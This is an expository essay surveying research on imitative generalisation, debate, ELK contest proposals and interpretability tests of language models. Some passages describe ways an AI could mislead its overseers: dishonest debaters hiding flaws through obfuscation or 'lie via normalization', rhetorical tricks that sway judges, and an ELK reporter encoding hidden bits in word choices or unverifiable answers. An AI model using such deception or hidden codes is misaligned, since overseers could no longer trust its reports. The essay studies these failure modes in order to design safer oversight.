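Using the text to make predictions is easier than judging it, because each prediction usually depends on only a small part of the text. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares the reader to someone who can search Wikipedia for a few hours before answering each question.

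With debate, two models with access to the whole text argue about what to predict, assuming that everything in the text is true. Suppose a photo shows a fluffy, wolf-like dog. One model argues for "husky" and cites a passage saying huskies often have blue eyes. The other argues for "malamute" and cites a passage saying malamutes are heavier. The first model points out that the dog has blue eyes and cites another passage saying malamutes have brown ones. The reader has looked at one photo and three sentences out of billions. If either model leaves out an important passage, its opponent has a reason to cite it.

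With amplification, the reader instead asks AI assistants narrower questions, such as which breeds the text describes as wolf-like. Each assistant can split its question further until every answer depends on a passage short enough to read.

In theory, a judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse debates in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation of s simple steps, the judge has to read at most

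log₂(s) + 3 bits,

where log₂(s) bits identify the disputed step and three more give its inputs and its claimed result. A calculation with a million steps needs about 23 bits, and doubling its length adds only one. However, the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and steps that have a definite right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would be this economical. A dispute about whether a dog looks like a wolf may never come down to a step that anyone can simply check.

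### The probability of a whole library

Judging the text is harder because Prior(z) covers all of it. On the most direct reading, Prior(z) is the probability that every statement in the text is true, so a single statement that is certainly false reduces it to zero. A text can also score badly when each statement is very likely to be true. If 1,000 statements are independent and each is 99.9 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If all 1,000 say the same thing in different words, the chance is still 99.9 per cent. The statements in a real library are partly related, so its probability lies between these extremes.

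The gap widens as the text grows. For a million statements, the logarithm of the prior would be about −1,000 if they were independent and −0.001 if they all meant the same thing. In the husky example, a difference of 5.3 units was enough to choose between two texts. A mistake about how the statements depend on one another could therefore outweigh everything else people know about the text.

Comparing two texts is easier than scoring one, and Barnes's version of the scheme asks people only for comparisons. Suppose two libraries are identical except that one contains the sentence s where the other has s′, and call everything they share R. Then

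Prior(z) / Prior(z′) = P(s | R) / P(s′ | R).

The probability of R cancels out, but people still have to judge each sentence in light of R, which is almost the whole library.

### From huskies to tomatoes

In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, discusses this problem with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger. Irving assumes that the background text would be a network that produces statements on request, since a single enormous document would be unworkable. (He also thinks the text would probably end up as the network's weights.)

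Irving imagines four statements about huskies that differ only slightly. One says "large" where another says "big", and one says huskies look like wolves where another says they are closely related to wolves. A fifth statement says tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each of the five is 90 per cent likely to be true. The four husky statements are so closely related that the chance of all four being true is also about 90 per cent. The chance of all five being true is about 81 per cent, or 0.9 × 0.9, because tomatoes have almost nothing to do with huskies.

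If every text fell into neat clusters like this, people could judge one statement from each cluster and multiply the results. But networks usually represent statements as points in a continuous space, like the latent codes in Christiano's plan for searching over texts. A program could move from the husky point to the tomato point in small steps and turn each point into a sentence. Each sentence would be closely related to the next, so there would be no natural boundary between clusters. People also couldn't assume that a statement depends on only a small, fixed number of neighbours, because smaller steps would always produce more of them.

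*Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a language model produced sequences of sentences. The sentences were almost always grammatical and usually similar in topic to their neighbours. But in one sequence, "i can't do it" came right before "i can do it". A text that makes both claims contradicts itself, so its prior probability is zero even if the rest of it is perfect.

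### Judging small groups of statements

People deal with complicated subjects by arguing from a few statements at a time. Irving therefore suggests an n-way assumption, under which people could compute the probability of the whole text from the probabilities of all groups of n statements. He says he does not know how to do this computation in general.

It is possible in simple cases. Suppose that the path from huskies to tomatoes has 500 statements and that each depends directly only on the one before it. Pairs are then enough, because

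P(z) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × … × P(s₅₀₀ | s₄₉₉).

If the first statement is 90 per cent likely, and each later one is 99.9 per cent likely when the one before it is true, the whole path of 500 statements has a probability of 0.9 × 0.999⁴⁹⁹, or 55 per cent. But if people say 99 per cent instead of 99.9, the result is 0.6 per cent. Few people can reliably tell those two levels of confidence apart, so small errors in judging pairs can make the total badly wrong even where the assumption holds.

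The assumption can also fail completely, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a fair four-sided die. Each event below is a pair of numbers and happens if the die lands on either one.

| Events | Chance of each event | Chance of any two together | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first row, a roll of 1 makes all three events happen. In the second, any two events can happen together, but all three cannot. Someone who knew only the probabilities of single events and pairs could not tell the rows apart. A dishonest debater could therefore give the correct probability for every pair and still claim that a self-contradictory text has a probability of 1/4.

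Ordinary sentences can have the same structure. "Huskies are heavier than greyhounds", "greyhounds are heavier than collies" and "collies are heavier than huskies" cannot all be true, but any two of them can. A loop of 100 breeds would give 100 statements of which any 99 are compatible, so checking statements in groups of any fixed size will miss some contradictions. Irving calls a similar strategy "lie via normalization". If a loop of related statements is too long for a single debate to cover, a debater can claim a high probability for whichever part is being debated, even though the claims are inconsistent around the whole loop.

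Checking statements in larger groups catches more contradictions but takes much more work. A text of 1,000 statements has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At one minute per group, people would need about 8,300 hours to judge all the pairs and 2.8 million hours for all the groups of three. Models could learn to imitate these judgements from a sample, but a sample might miss the few groups that contain a contradiction.

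Shah worried that a sufficiently intelligent system would find misleading arguments wherever the assumption was not exactly true, and suggested increasing n as systems improved. Irving replied that an approximate assumption can be safe if it leaves enough margin for error. For example, computers round numbers, but some calculations have a proven limit on the rounding error, which even a highly intelligent system can't find an input to exceed. Nobody has proved such a limit for judging texts, and both agreed that people would first have to understand how the assumption fails.

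### Splitting the text in half

Shah also argued that ordinary debate might already be able to estimate Prior(z). In his example, debater A says the text has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is 10⁻¹³ for the first half times 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half if the first is true. Debater B accepts the first figure but says the second should be 10⁻¹¹, which would make the product 10⁻²⁴. They then split the second half and keep splitting the same way until they disagree about a single sentence. A text with a billion sentences would take only about 30 splits.

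Irving answered that people play almost no part in this procedure until the end, when they judge one or two statements. If those judgements could recover the probability of the whole text, the procedure would be relying on a 2-way assumption. Shah replied that the last question is how likely the sentence is given all the others, which people could not answer immediately either. The debaters would have to keep debating it, quoting from the rest of the text as they would from any large reference work. He asked why that should be harder than an ordinary debate.

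Irving did not accept the argument that debate must work for this question because it works for others. He had tried and failed to imagine what the debaters would say, and he took this as some evidence that a workable procedure may not exist, or would at least take effort to find. A debater can quote a single passage that contradicts the disputed sentence, but no short quotation can show a judge that thousands of passages each make it slightly less likely.

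A known weakness of debate makes Irving's concern more serious. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number, the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which.

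In the proposed solution, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives probabilities for the parts. To win, the prover must identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins, so hiding a flaw no longer helps the prover. The estimator has to consider every combination of true and false parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations and 30 have more than a billion, so each step can involve only a few parts.

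The method also requires arguments to be stable. If each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a chance of at most ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Then ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The claim "Everything in this text is true" is as unstable as a claim can be. If each of 1,000 statements has a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, and no two are ever false together, then one is always false, so the claim is certain to be wrong and ρ is 1,000. The method saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts, and it rejects a correct argument if the prover cannot find a stable way to present it. Rejecting such arguments makes the method safer, but it could also reject a good background text.

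### Consistency between debates

A model can also contradict itself across debates without doing so in any one of them. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that higher minimum wages make sense only if it does not. A model could recommend stimulus in one debate and higher minimum wages in another, and neither transcript would show the conflict.

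Hubinger suggests letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said if asked a different question, so that the judge would see both recommendations together. This rule would reward a model for giving consistent answers across all possible debates, which is close to what Prior(z) should measure.

The debater still has to find the conflict and explain it briefly. Hubinger notes that this resembles the n-way assumption, since it supposes that a small amount of information can show a person what is wrong. An inconsistency spread across a long loop of statements might have no short explanation. He also suggests that transcripts could link to further text, which the judge could ask the model to explain. This would let a debate refer to far more material, although he is unsure how much it would help in practice.

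A text can also be consistent but false. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested an AI judge on 632 sentences from summaries of news articles. Without the articles, the judge flagged 93 per cent of the sentences with errors, but also 80 per cent of the correct ones. With the articles, the latter figure fell to 31 per cent. The summaries were internally consistent, so checking them for contradictions could not reveal where they departed from the articles. A background text must also fit the training data, which would expose some consistent falsehoods, but not those that matter only after the data shift.

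### Judges who have not read the source

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the standard design for testing debate with judges who cannot see the relevant text. Two models read a passage and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, and the judge sees only what they write. Earlier studies found that judges were more accurate in this setting with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage, so some of the benefit seems to come from finding evidence. This is encouraging for prediction from a huge text, where finding the right passages is much of the work, but less so for judging whether the text is plausible.

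In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they had not read. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

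Participants chose correctly 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this difference may reflect how hard the stories were. Overall accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants who gave physical evidence as a reason for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave only other reasons. Judges might therefore do better if the procedure directed them to the cited passages and away from the rhetoric.

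In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims using their own knowledge instead of a hidden passage. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief about the topic, which kept initial accuracy low.

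| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, and combining several people's verdicts gave the highest accuracy. But even that was wrong on more than a third of the questions, which is a high error rate for judgements that determine an AI's background knowledge.

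AI judges would be cheaper, but debate helped them less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Most other models showed no significant change when the researchers had not given them a prior belief.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. They had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or grid puzzle, another criticise the solution and a weaker model judge it. Criticism improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so long exchanges may be unnecessary. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and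 a judge can check a program or a puzzle much more easily than a claim about an entire library.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Wikipedia is roughly the kind of text that imitative generalisation would need people to judge. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built an AI assistant that takes a fact, searches the rest of the encyclopedia for passages that might contradict it and explains any conflict. They ran it on 700 randomly chosen facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. At least 3.3 per cent of the facts therefore conflict with another, and the true share is probably higher because the assistant may have missed some conflicts.

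If Prior(z) is the probability that every statement is true, Wikipedia's prior is zero because it contradicts itself, even though it is one of the world's most useful reference works. Many of its contradictions are minor. Of the 331 the researchers collected, almost a quarter were numbers that differed by one, often in dates. Attaching a probability to each statement, as Irving suggests, would help, because a text can give two possible birth years a 50 per cent chance each without contradicting itself. But people would then have to judge whether billions of probabilities were reasonable.

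Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies per hour with the assistant than with their usual tools. The best fully automatic system was much less reliable. Given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact, it would rate the contradicted one as more suspicious only about 75 per cent of the time. People would still have to check what such systems flagged. The researchers' estimates imply that Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion facts. If the assistant flagged 44 in every 700, people would have about 150 million to check. At five minutes each, this would take more than 6,000 years of full-time work, and the checks would find only contradictions between passages, not the long loops that worry Irving.

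### Paying for judgement or leaving knowledge out

Designers could accept this extra work and use more judges, larger groups of statements and longer debates. That would make the system less competitive with a baseline network, which needs none of this work. A search that changes a few sentences at a time would not have to repeat all of it, but every change could affect how plausible the other sentences were.

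The alternative is to leave out what people cannot judge. Irving doubts that debate could in practice reproduce all the structure in a network's knowledge, so he suggests that the system report uncertainty on any question debate fails to resolve. He hopes debate could still resolve a vast number of questions.

The confidence ratings that Carro and colleagues collected give a rough idea of what a cut-off might involve. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3 per cent of verdicts were correct. Keeping only verdicts given with at least 85 per cent confidence raised this to 75 per cent but discarded almost three quarters of them. If people judged a background text this way, they would discard most of it and still misjudge a quarter of what remained. Experts with more time would presumably do better than online volunteers who had read a few hundred words.

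A cut-off would disproportionately remove judgements based on many weak clues, because a debater cannot defend them with a short argument, as they could a clear rule. It would therefore remove much of the knowledge that gives networks their advantage over written rules.

In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving argued that some of what a network knows is statistical, and he did not see how anyone could explain it to people without a simplifying assumption. He saw two ways to stay safe. The simplification might miss so little that ordinary safety margins would cover the difference. Otherwise, designers would have to restrict the system to acting on knowledge that people could interpret, even when its other knowledge would have improved its predictions.

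## Mixed designs that keep some knowledge in a network

A system limited to knowledge that people can read would lose whatever nobody can write down. Several designs are meant to reduce that loss by keeping part of the knowledge in a neural network, so that people read only the rest. They differ in which part people read, and therefore in what people have to trust without checking.

### Text written on demand

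Christiano's original proposal already included a design of this kind. Nobody can write out a text of trillions of words, but a model M could produce any piece of it when asked. In the simplest version, M is given a number i and returns the ith word. Christiano thought this unlikely to work and preferred the tree of explanations, which M could unpack one step at a time. If each explanation mentions ten simpler objects, and twelve rounds of explanation lead to plain sentences, the tree has a trillion sentences at the bottom, but a person following one line of questions reads only twelve explanations. Irving adds that the truth of a statement depends on what its terms mean, so people should also be able to ask M what "husky" and "fluffy" mean.

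This creates a problem for the search, because the model that imitates the reader needs the background text as an input and can't take in the whole of M. Christiano therefore uses a latent code here too, so that M can produce many different libraries, depending on the code. Designers would use amplification to train M to write the kinds of library that people with AI assistants might come up with. A program would then search for the highest-scoring code, using the same formula as before with the code in place of z. The result is a list of numbers, and people can read the library it encodes only by using M to unpack it a piece at a time.

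The code means only what M writes when given it, so in principle the code can't contain hidden information. But the model of the reader works directly from the code, and people can check its answers against the unpacked text for only a sample of questions. The design therefore gives up a fixed document that anyone could read, and it adds two networks that have to agree with each other.

One commenter asked whether this brings back the problem the scheme was meant to solve. People would need networks to help them consult the library when they label D*, and those networks might behave differently on D* than on D. Christiano answered that designers should train the networks on both D and D*, or train separate networks for each, and never train on one set and run on the other.

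He also considered whether a part of the library that matters only for D* might escape notice while the system learns from D. The model that estimates the library's plausibility would have an incentive to look up that part, because it would show that the library is more complex than necessary. Every part of the library should therefore come up somewhere in the tree of questions, even if no person ever reads it. This answer assumes that amplification or debate can judge the whole library, which Irving doubts.

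### From a library to something like the weights

About a year after his original post, Christiano changed his mind about the size of z, the background text. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he had pictured it as much bigger than a network, with another network condensing it, but now expected it to be roughly the same size as the baseline network's weights. To be competitive, z only has to match the baseline network. That network's weights are already a condensed record of what it learned from D, so a z that held as much as the weights would be enough.

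That argument concerns size, but Christiano also came to think that z would have to "reflect something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", by which he meant the baseline. Gradient descent has already found the network's working method, and a text that reached the same predictions by a different method might need far more steps or be much harder to find. Irving came to a similar view, writing that "z-is-weights is a likely endpoint". On this view, the system stores no statements and produces them only when someone asks.

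Gradient descent supplies the knowledge in this design, so nobody has to search for a good text, and the hard part becomes making the weights legible. Christiano said this seemed really hard and might in some sense just restate the original problem. He planned to begin with an easier case, in which a person has plenty of time to study an object as large as the network, and expected it would then be straightforward to extend the method to people with limited time. That expectation looks optimistic, because people have trouble judging even a thousand related statements.

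### A standard that allows no exceptions

Christiano holds such designs to a demanding standard. The Alignment Research Center, which he founded, ran a contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem illustrated by the AI that guards a diamond. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the center applies the same worst-case test as before and asks for a training strategy with no known counterexample.

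One suggestion was to reward a network during training for being easy to inspect. The objection was that the most accurate network might reason in terms that people do not share. A developer who forced it into familiar terms would then get worse predictions and lose to a developer who did not. Christiano agreed that this was the hard case. To stay competitive, he argued, designers must show that if an alien model reaches some level of performance, a comprehensible model can reach it too. The only way he saw to establish this was to show that every model has a comprehensible counterpart with the same behaviour and similar complexity. Put more formally, for every network N there must be a legible model H such that

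H(x) = N(x) for every input x, and size(H) ≤ k × size(N),

where k is a fairly small number.

A printout of the weights meets both conditions but is not legible, so the claim depends on what counts as legible. Experiments cannot prove the claim, because it covers every possible network. It is also hard to refute by experiment. For example, Stockfish's network beats the best evaluation function that people have written, but a better readable function may exist.

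Even a proof that H exists might not help anyone find it. The centre's *ELK prize results* notes that many experts think it plausible that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could do anything with them except run them. If someone scrambled a readable program this way, the original would be a legible counterpart, but nobody could recover it from the scrambled version in a reasonable time.

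Christiano was also asked about a less demanding standard, which would accept a large loss of capability in return for a method that works. He said he didn't know of an easy way to make that trade for systems with superhuman abilities. Developers could train a model to predict what people would conclude with help from science and debate, but the model would then be limited to what people can work out. So it is unknown how much capability a superhuman system would lose if it had to be fully legible, and developers might not be able to make up the loss with more computation.

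### Networks with written labels

If z has to resemble a network's weights, people might still understand it with the help of written notes. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes suggests making z a neural network annotated with what its parts do. For example, the notes might list neuron 327 as responding to dog ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. A person labelling a photograph would assume that the notes are correct, run the network on the photograph, and use the results to decide on a breed.

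The search would adjust the weights and the descriptions together, and people would judge whether the descriptions make sense given how the parts connect. Barnes proposes starting from a network already trained on D, which would contain many useful features. Gradient descent could then do much of the search, and the text would be far shorter. A person would take 40 minutes to read a thousand descriptions of ten words each.

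Mixed designs need less text mainly because they leave some parts unexplained. A blind labeller would not need pixel-by-pixel instructions for finding an ear, because the network would find the ear and label it.

The difficulty is making sure that the labels are true. Suppose the network's score for "husky" is

2.0 × snow + 0.1 × pointed ears + 0.1 × fluffy coat.

The formula works well on the training photographs, where every husky stands on snow. In the check Barnes has in mind, a person reads the formula, sees that snow alone would be enough to produce the answer "husky", and gives the formula a low prior.

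Suppose the search swaps two labels, so that the snow detector becomes "fluffy coat" and the coat detector becomes "snow". The formula now seems sensible, and the network's predictions are the same. To catch the mistake, people have to examine the detector itself, which is one of the parts the design lets them skip. They could do so without knowing any breeds. If the "fluffy coat" detector responded strongly to a photograph of a greyhound on snow, they would know the label was false, and the unlabelled photographs in D* might well include one. But this test requires people to recognise a fluffy coat by sight, and they have no comparable way to check many of the features that researchers have named in protein models.

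Barnes accepts that the design leaves a basic question open, because nobody knows what combination of weights and labels would let a person use everything a network has learned or judge whether that knowledge is plausible.

The annotated network is closely related to Microscope AI, an idea associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a network, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge to help people do the task themselves, without ever using the network directly. Barnes sees two safety advantages in this. Nobody deploys anything that resembles an agent, and people can inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it, so a concept that generalises badly should not surprise them.

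Both proposals need the network's knowledge in a form that people can understand. Microscope AI extracts it after training, while imitative generalisation searches for it directly. The annotated network falls between the two, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether imitative generalisation becomes Microscope AI once z has to resemble the weights. Even if it does, a labeller with an annotated network can still run it and benefit from parts that nobody understands. Microscope AI doesn't run the network, so it loses every skill that people cannot learn from studying it.

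### Short theories and a large network to apply them

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes dividing the knowledge differently. It describes Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model is a network that generates theories, each made up of statements about the world and the causal links between them. A second network, the inference machine, estimates the probability that one statement is true given others.

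The world model should weigh theories by Bayes's rule, as imitative generalisation does, but the prior depends on a theory's length rather than human opinion. The prior falls exponentially with length, so each extra bit might halve it. At that rate, if the snow rule took ten fewer bits to state than the wolf-like description of huskies, its prior would be 1,024 times higher. Human judgement would enter mainly through the language for stating theories. A language with a short term for "wolf-like" and no short way to mention pixels would favour the wolf-like description, which is the better rule. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open. They think language models may be good at proposing theories, because people write so much about causes and explanations.

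Scientist AI also averages over theories instead of choosing one. Suppose the two husky rules are equally probable, and for a husky on grass one gives the label "husky" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The system would report the average, 0.5, which expresses complete uncertainty about the label. A system that had settled on one rule would be confident even if that rule was wrong. Bengio and colleagues want to apply the same caution to actions, blocking any that a sufficiently plausible theory predicts would be harmful.

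They argue that the design could be competitive because describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. DeepMind's Go programs became superhuman by training on computer games generated from those rules. Similarly, the inference machine could train on unlimited examples generated from the theories, so its accuracy would depend on available computation rather than the amount of real data.

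Limits on computation would still influence which theories the system prefers. The system has to work out what a theory predicts in order to judge it, so it will underestimate theories whose predictions take too much computation. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules, and biology over chemistry for even larger systems. The preferred theories would be less general and less accurate in principle, but more useful when computation is limited.

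People could read the theories if they were written in a readable language, but they couldn't read the reasoning that leads from a theory to an answer. Similarly, someone who has read the rules of Go still doesn't know why a program prefers one move to another. Bengio and colleagues instead offer a mathematical guarantee that, apart from some special cases, the correct probabilities are the unique best solution to the training problem. Answers should therefore improve as computation increases. With limited computation, people would have to rely on estimates of the remaining error and set cautious thresholds.

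So far, researchers have applied these training methods only to specialised theories short enough for fairly small networks to write. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that systems with an explicit model of the world have done best in games and simulations, where the rules are given, and generally less well where they must learn the rules. Go and physics are favourable examples because their laws are short. If identifying a dog breed depends on a thousand weak clues, a theory of dog breeds may not be much shorter than the network that recognises them.

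### Predictions that pass through questions

*ELK contest submission*, by Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, leaves the network's internal knowledge unreadable but restricts how it can be passed on. It splits the system that guards the diamond into two parts. The reporter has access to everything the network has worked out about the room and answers questions in ordinary language. The predictor has to forecast the video, but it can learn what is happening only by questioning the reporter.

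The design rewards honest answers from the reporter. If the reporter described only what a person would believe after watching the cameras, the predictor would lack information about tricks that the cameras do not show and would make worse forecasts. An accurate answer about whether someone is tampering with a camera would improve those forecasts. The reporter is also trained on questions that people have answered, to keep its language close to normal.

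Krakovna and colleagues identified two ways for this to fail. The predictor's questions might make the reporter repeat its raw input, or the reporter's answers might contain a hidden code. Suppose an answer contains 20 places where two wordings are equally natural, such as "big" and "large". The choices can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million messages, without a person noticing. This is the same kind of leakage as in the concept scores for birds.

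Their remedy is to penalise answers that are long, unpredictable or unlike human speech. They accept that these penalties could make the system less competitive, particularly the one on length, which would remove useful detail along with hidden codes. The loss might be small if a brief summary is enough for a good forecast, for example when the only important fact is whether the diamond is in the room. Fifty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about 10^15 situations, but they could not describe every shadow in the video, and a baseline network would have no such limit.

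The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, including this one. It considered codes based on wording fairly easy to block, for example by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. It still objected that a reporter could hide information in its answers about facts that people cannot check. If nobody can see the far side of the moon, answers about it can serve as a code without contradicting anything. Designers could rule out questions about the moon, but a burglary also involves many facts that cannot be checked from the camera footage. Even the answer to whether anyone has tampered with the cameras could become part of the code, and people could then no longer use it to find out what happened.

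The centre did not claim that a network could always do this. It called the possibility an additional pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to designs that failed only under that assumption. The people who wrote the proposal agreed, in a comment on it, that a penalty for unpredictable answers does not solve the general problem.

### How much of a language model descriptions capture

Annotated networks and Microscope AI both depend on how much of a network's behaviour its descriptions can reproduce. Researchers have tested this by replacing part of a language model with descriptions and measuring how much worse it becomes at predicting text. They usually start by finding features with a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool, as researchers did with protein models. Gao and colleagues extended this method to GPT-4 in 2024. But as with ESMFold, putting the features' exact strengths back into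 the model does not test their descriptions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested the names as well, and cited Barnes's proposal as a forerunner of their work. They trained a substitute for one part of the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model with 160 million weights. The substitute had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active for each token. A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of a feature, based on passages in which it was active. Another model, Llama 3 8B, used the explanation to rate from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be in a new passage. Paulo and Belrose put these predicted strengths into Pythia in place of the real ones.

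They compared the results with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through its training.

| What replaces this part of the sixth layer | Pythia then predicts about as well as a version trained on |
|---|---|
| Features with their exact strengths | 25% of the data |
| Features with strengths predicted from the explanations | 10–15% of the data |
| Zeros, which remove the substitute's output | Roughly the same 10–15% |

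The explanations therefore did little or no better than deleting this part of the model. A similar test on another set of features in the same layer gave similar results. The test was also fairly lenient, because the explanations only had to predict when each feature was active. The weights still determined how an active feature affected the rest of the model.

Most of the failure came from false alarms. When a feature was inactive, predictions based on the explanations were right about 80 per cent of the time. With more than 32,000 inactive features, that leaves some 6,500 false alarms for each token, compared with 32 features that are really active. Keeping false alarms down to 32 would require 99.9 per cent accuracy on inactive features. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, but this also switched off many features that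 Llama had identified correctly.

An explanation such as "words about the sea" can therefore be true but far too vague to replace the feature. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the model that writes the explanations pairs of very similar features, so that it describes how they differ, as the chick-sexing sheet did for males and females.

Using the explanations also took more than a million times the computation of the original model, even though they replaced only part of one layer. For every token that Pythia predicted, Llama had to evaluate 32,768 explanations, and Llama has 50 times as many weights as Pythia. Better explanations would not reduce this computation unless the system could find the few relevant ones without evaluating them all.

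These results come from a small model, single-sentence explanations and a reader that is weak by current standards, so they do not show how well descriptions could do at their best. A more recent study instead looked for the parts of a model's internal activity that are already linked to words.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they calculated

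J = the average of ∂(final internal state)/∂(internal state at this layer),

taken over a thousand passages and over the current and later positions in each. This measures how a small change at that layer tends to affect what the model writes, now or later. Combining J with the model's usual method of choosing words gives a direction in its internal numbers for each word in its vocabulary. If the current state points strongly in the direction for "nine", the model is in a position to bring up nine, whether or not it ever does.

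In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers. For short chains of reasoning like this, a list of words can give a good idea of the intermediate steps.

Only a small part of the model's activity has this form. At any layer, combinations of up to about 25 word directions accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the internal numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representations of particular concepts into a part that word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held 6 to 7 per cent of the variation but largely controlled what the model reported. In one test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, exchanged one sport's representation for another's, and checked whether the new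 sport became one of the model's top five answers.

| What the researchers exchanged | Success across 14 categories, including sports |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of each concept that word directions could reproduce | 59% |
| The rest of each concept | 5% |

Words account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal numbers, but variation is a poor measure of how useful those numbers are, so the figures don't show how much of the model's ability words capture. When the researchers suppressed the part linked to words, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Words seem to capture an important part of deliberate reasoning and much less of the automatic processing behind fluent language. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so longer descriptions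 might capture more.

What the model can put into words also depends on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" was not among the leading words at any position in the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model must have used the grammatical fact both times, but it linked the fact to a word only when the question required it. A system that writes text on demand could therefore express knowledge that was not previously in words. But knowing only that the next word is an adjective leaves thousands of options, and the model had enough information to choose "unacceptable".
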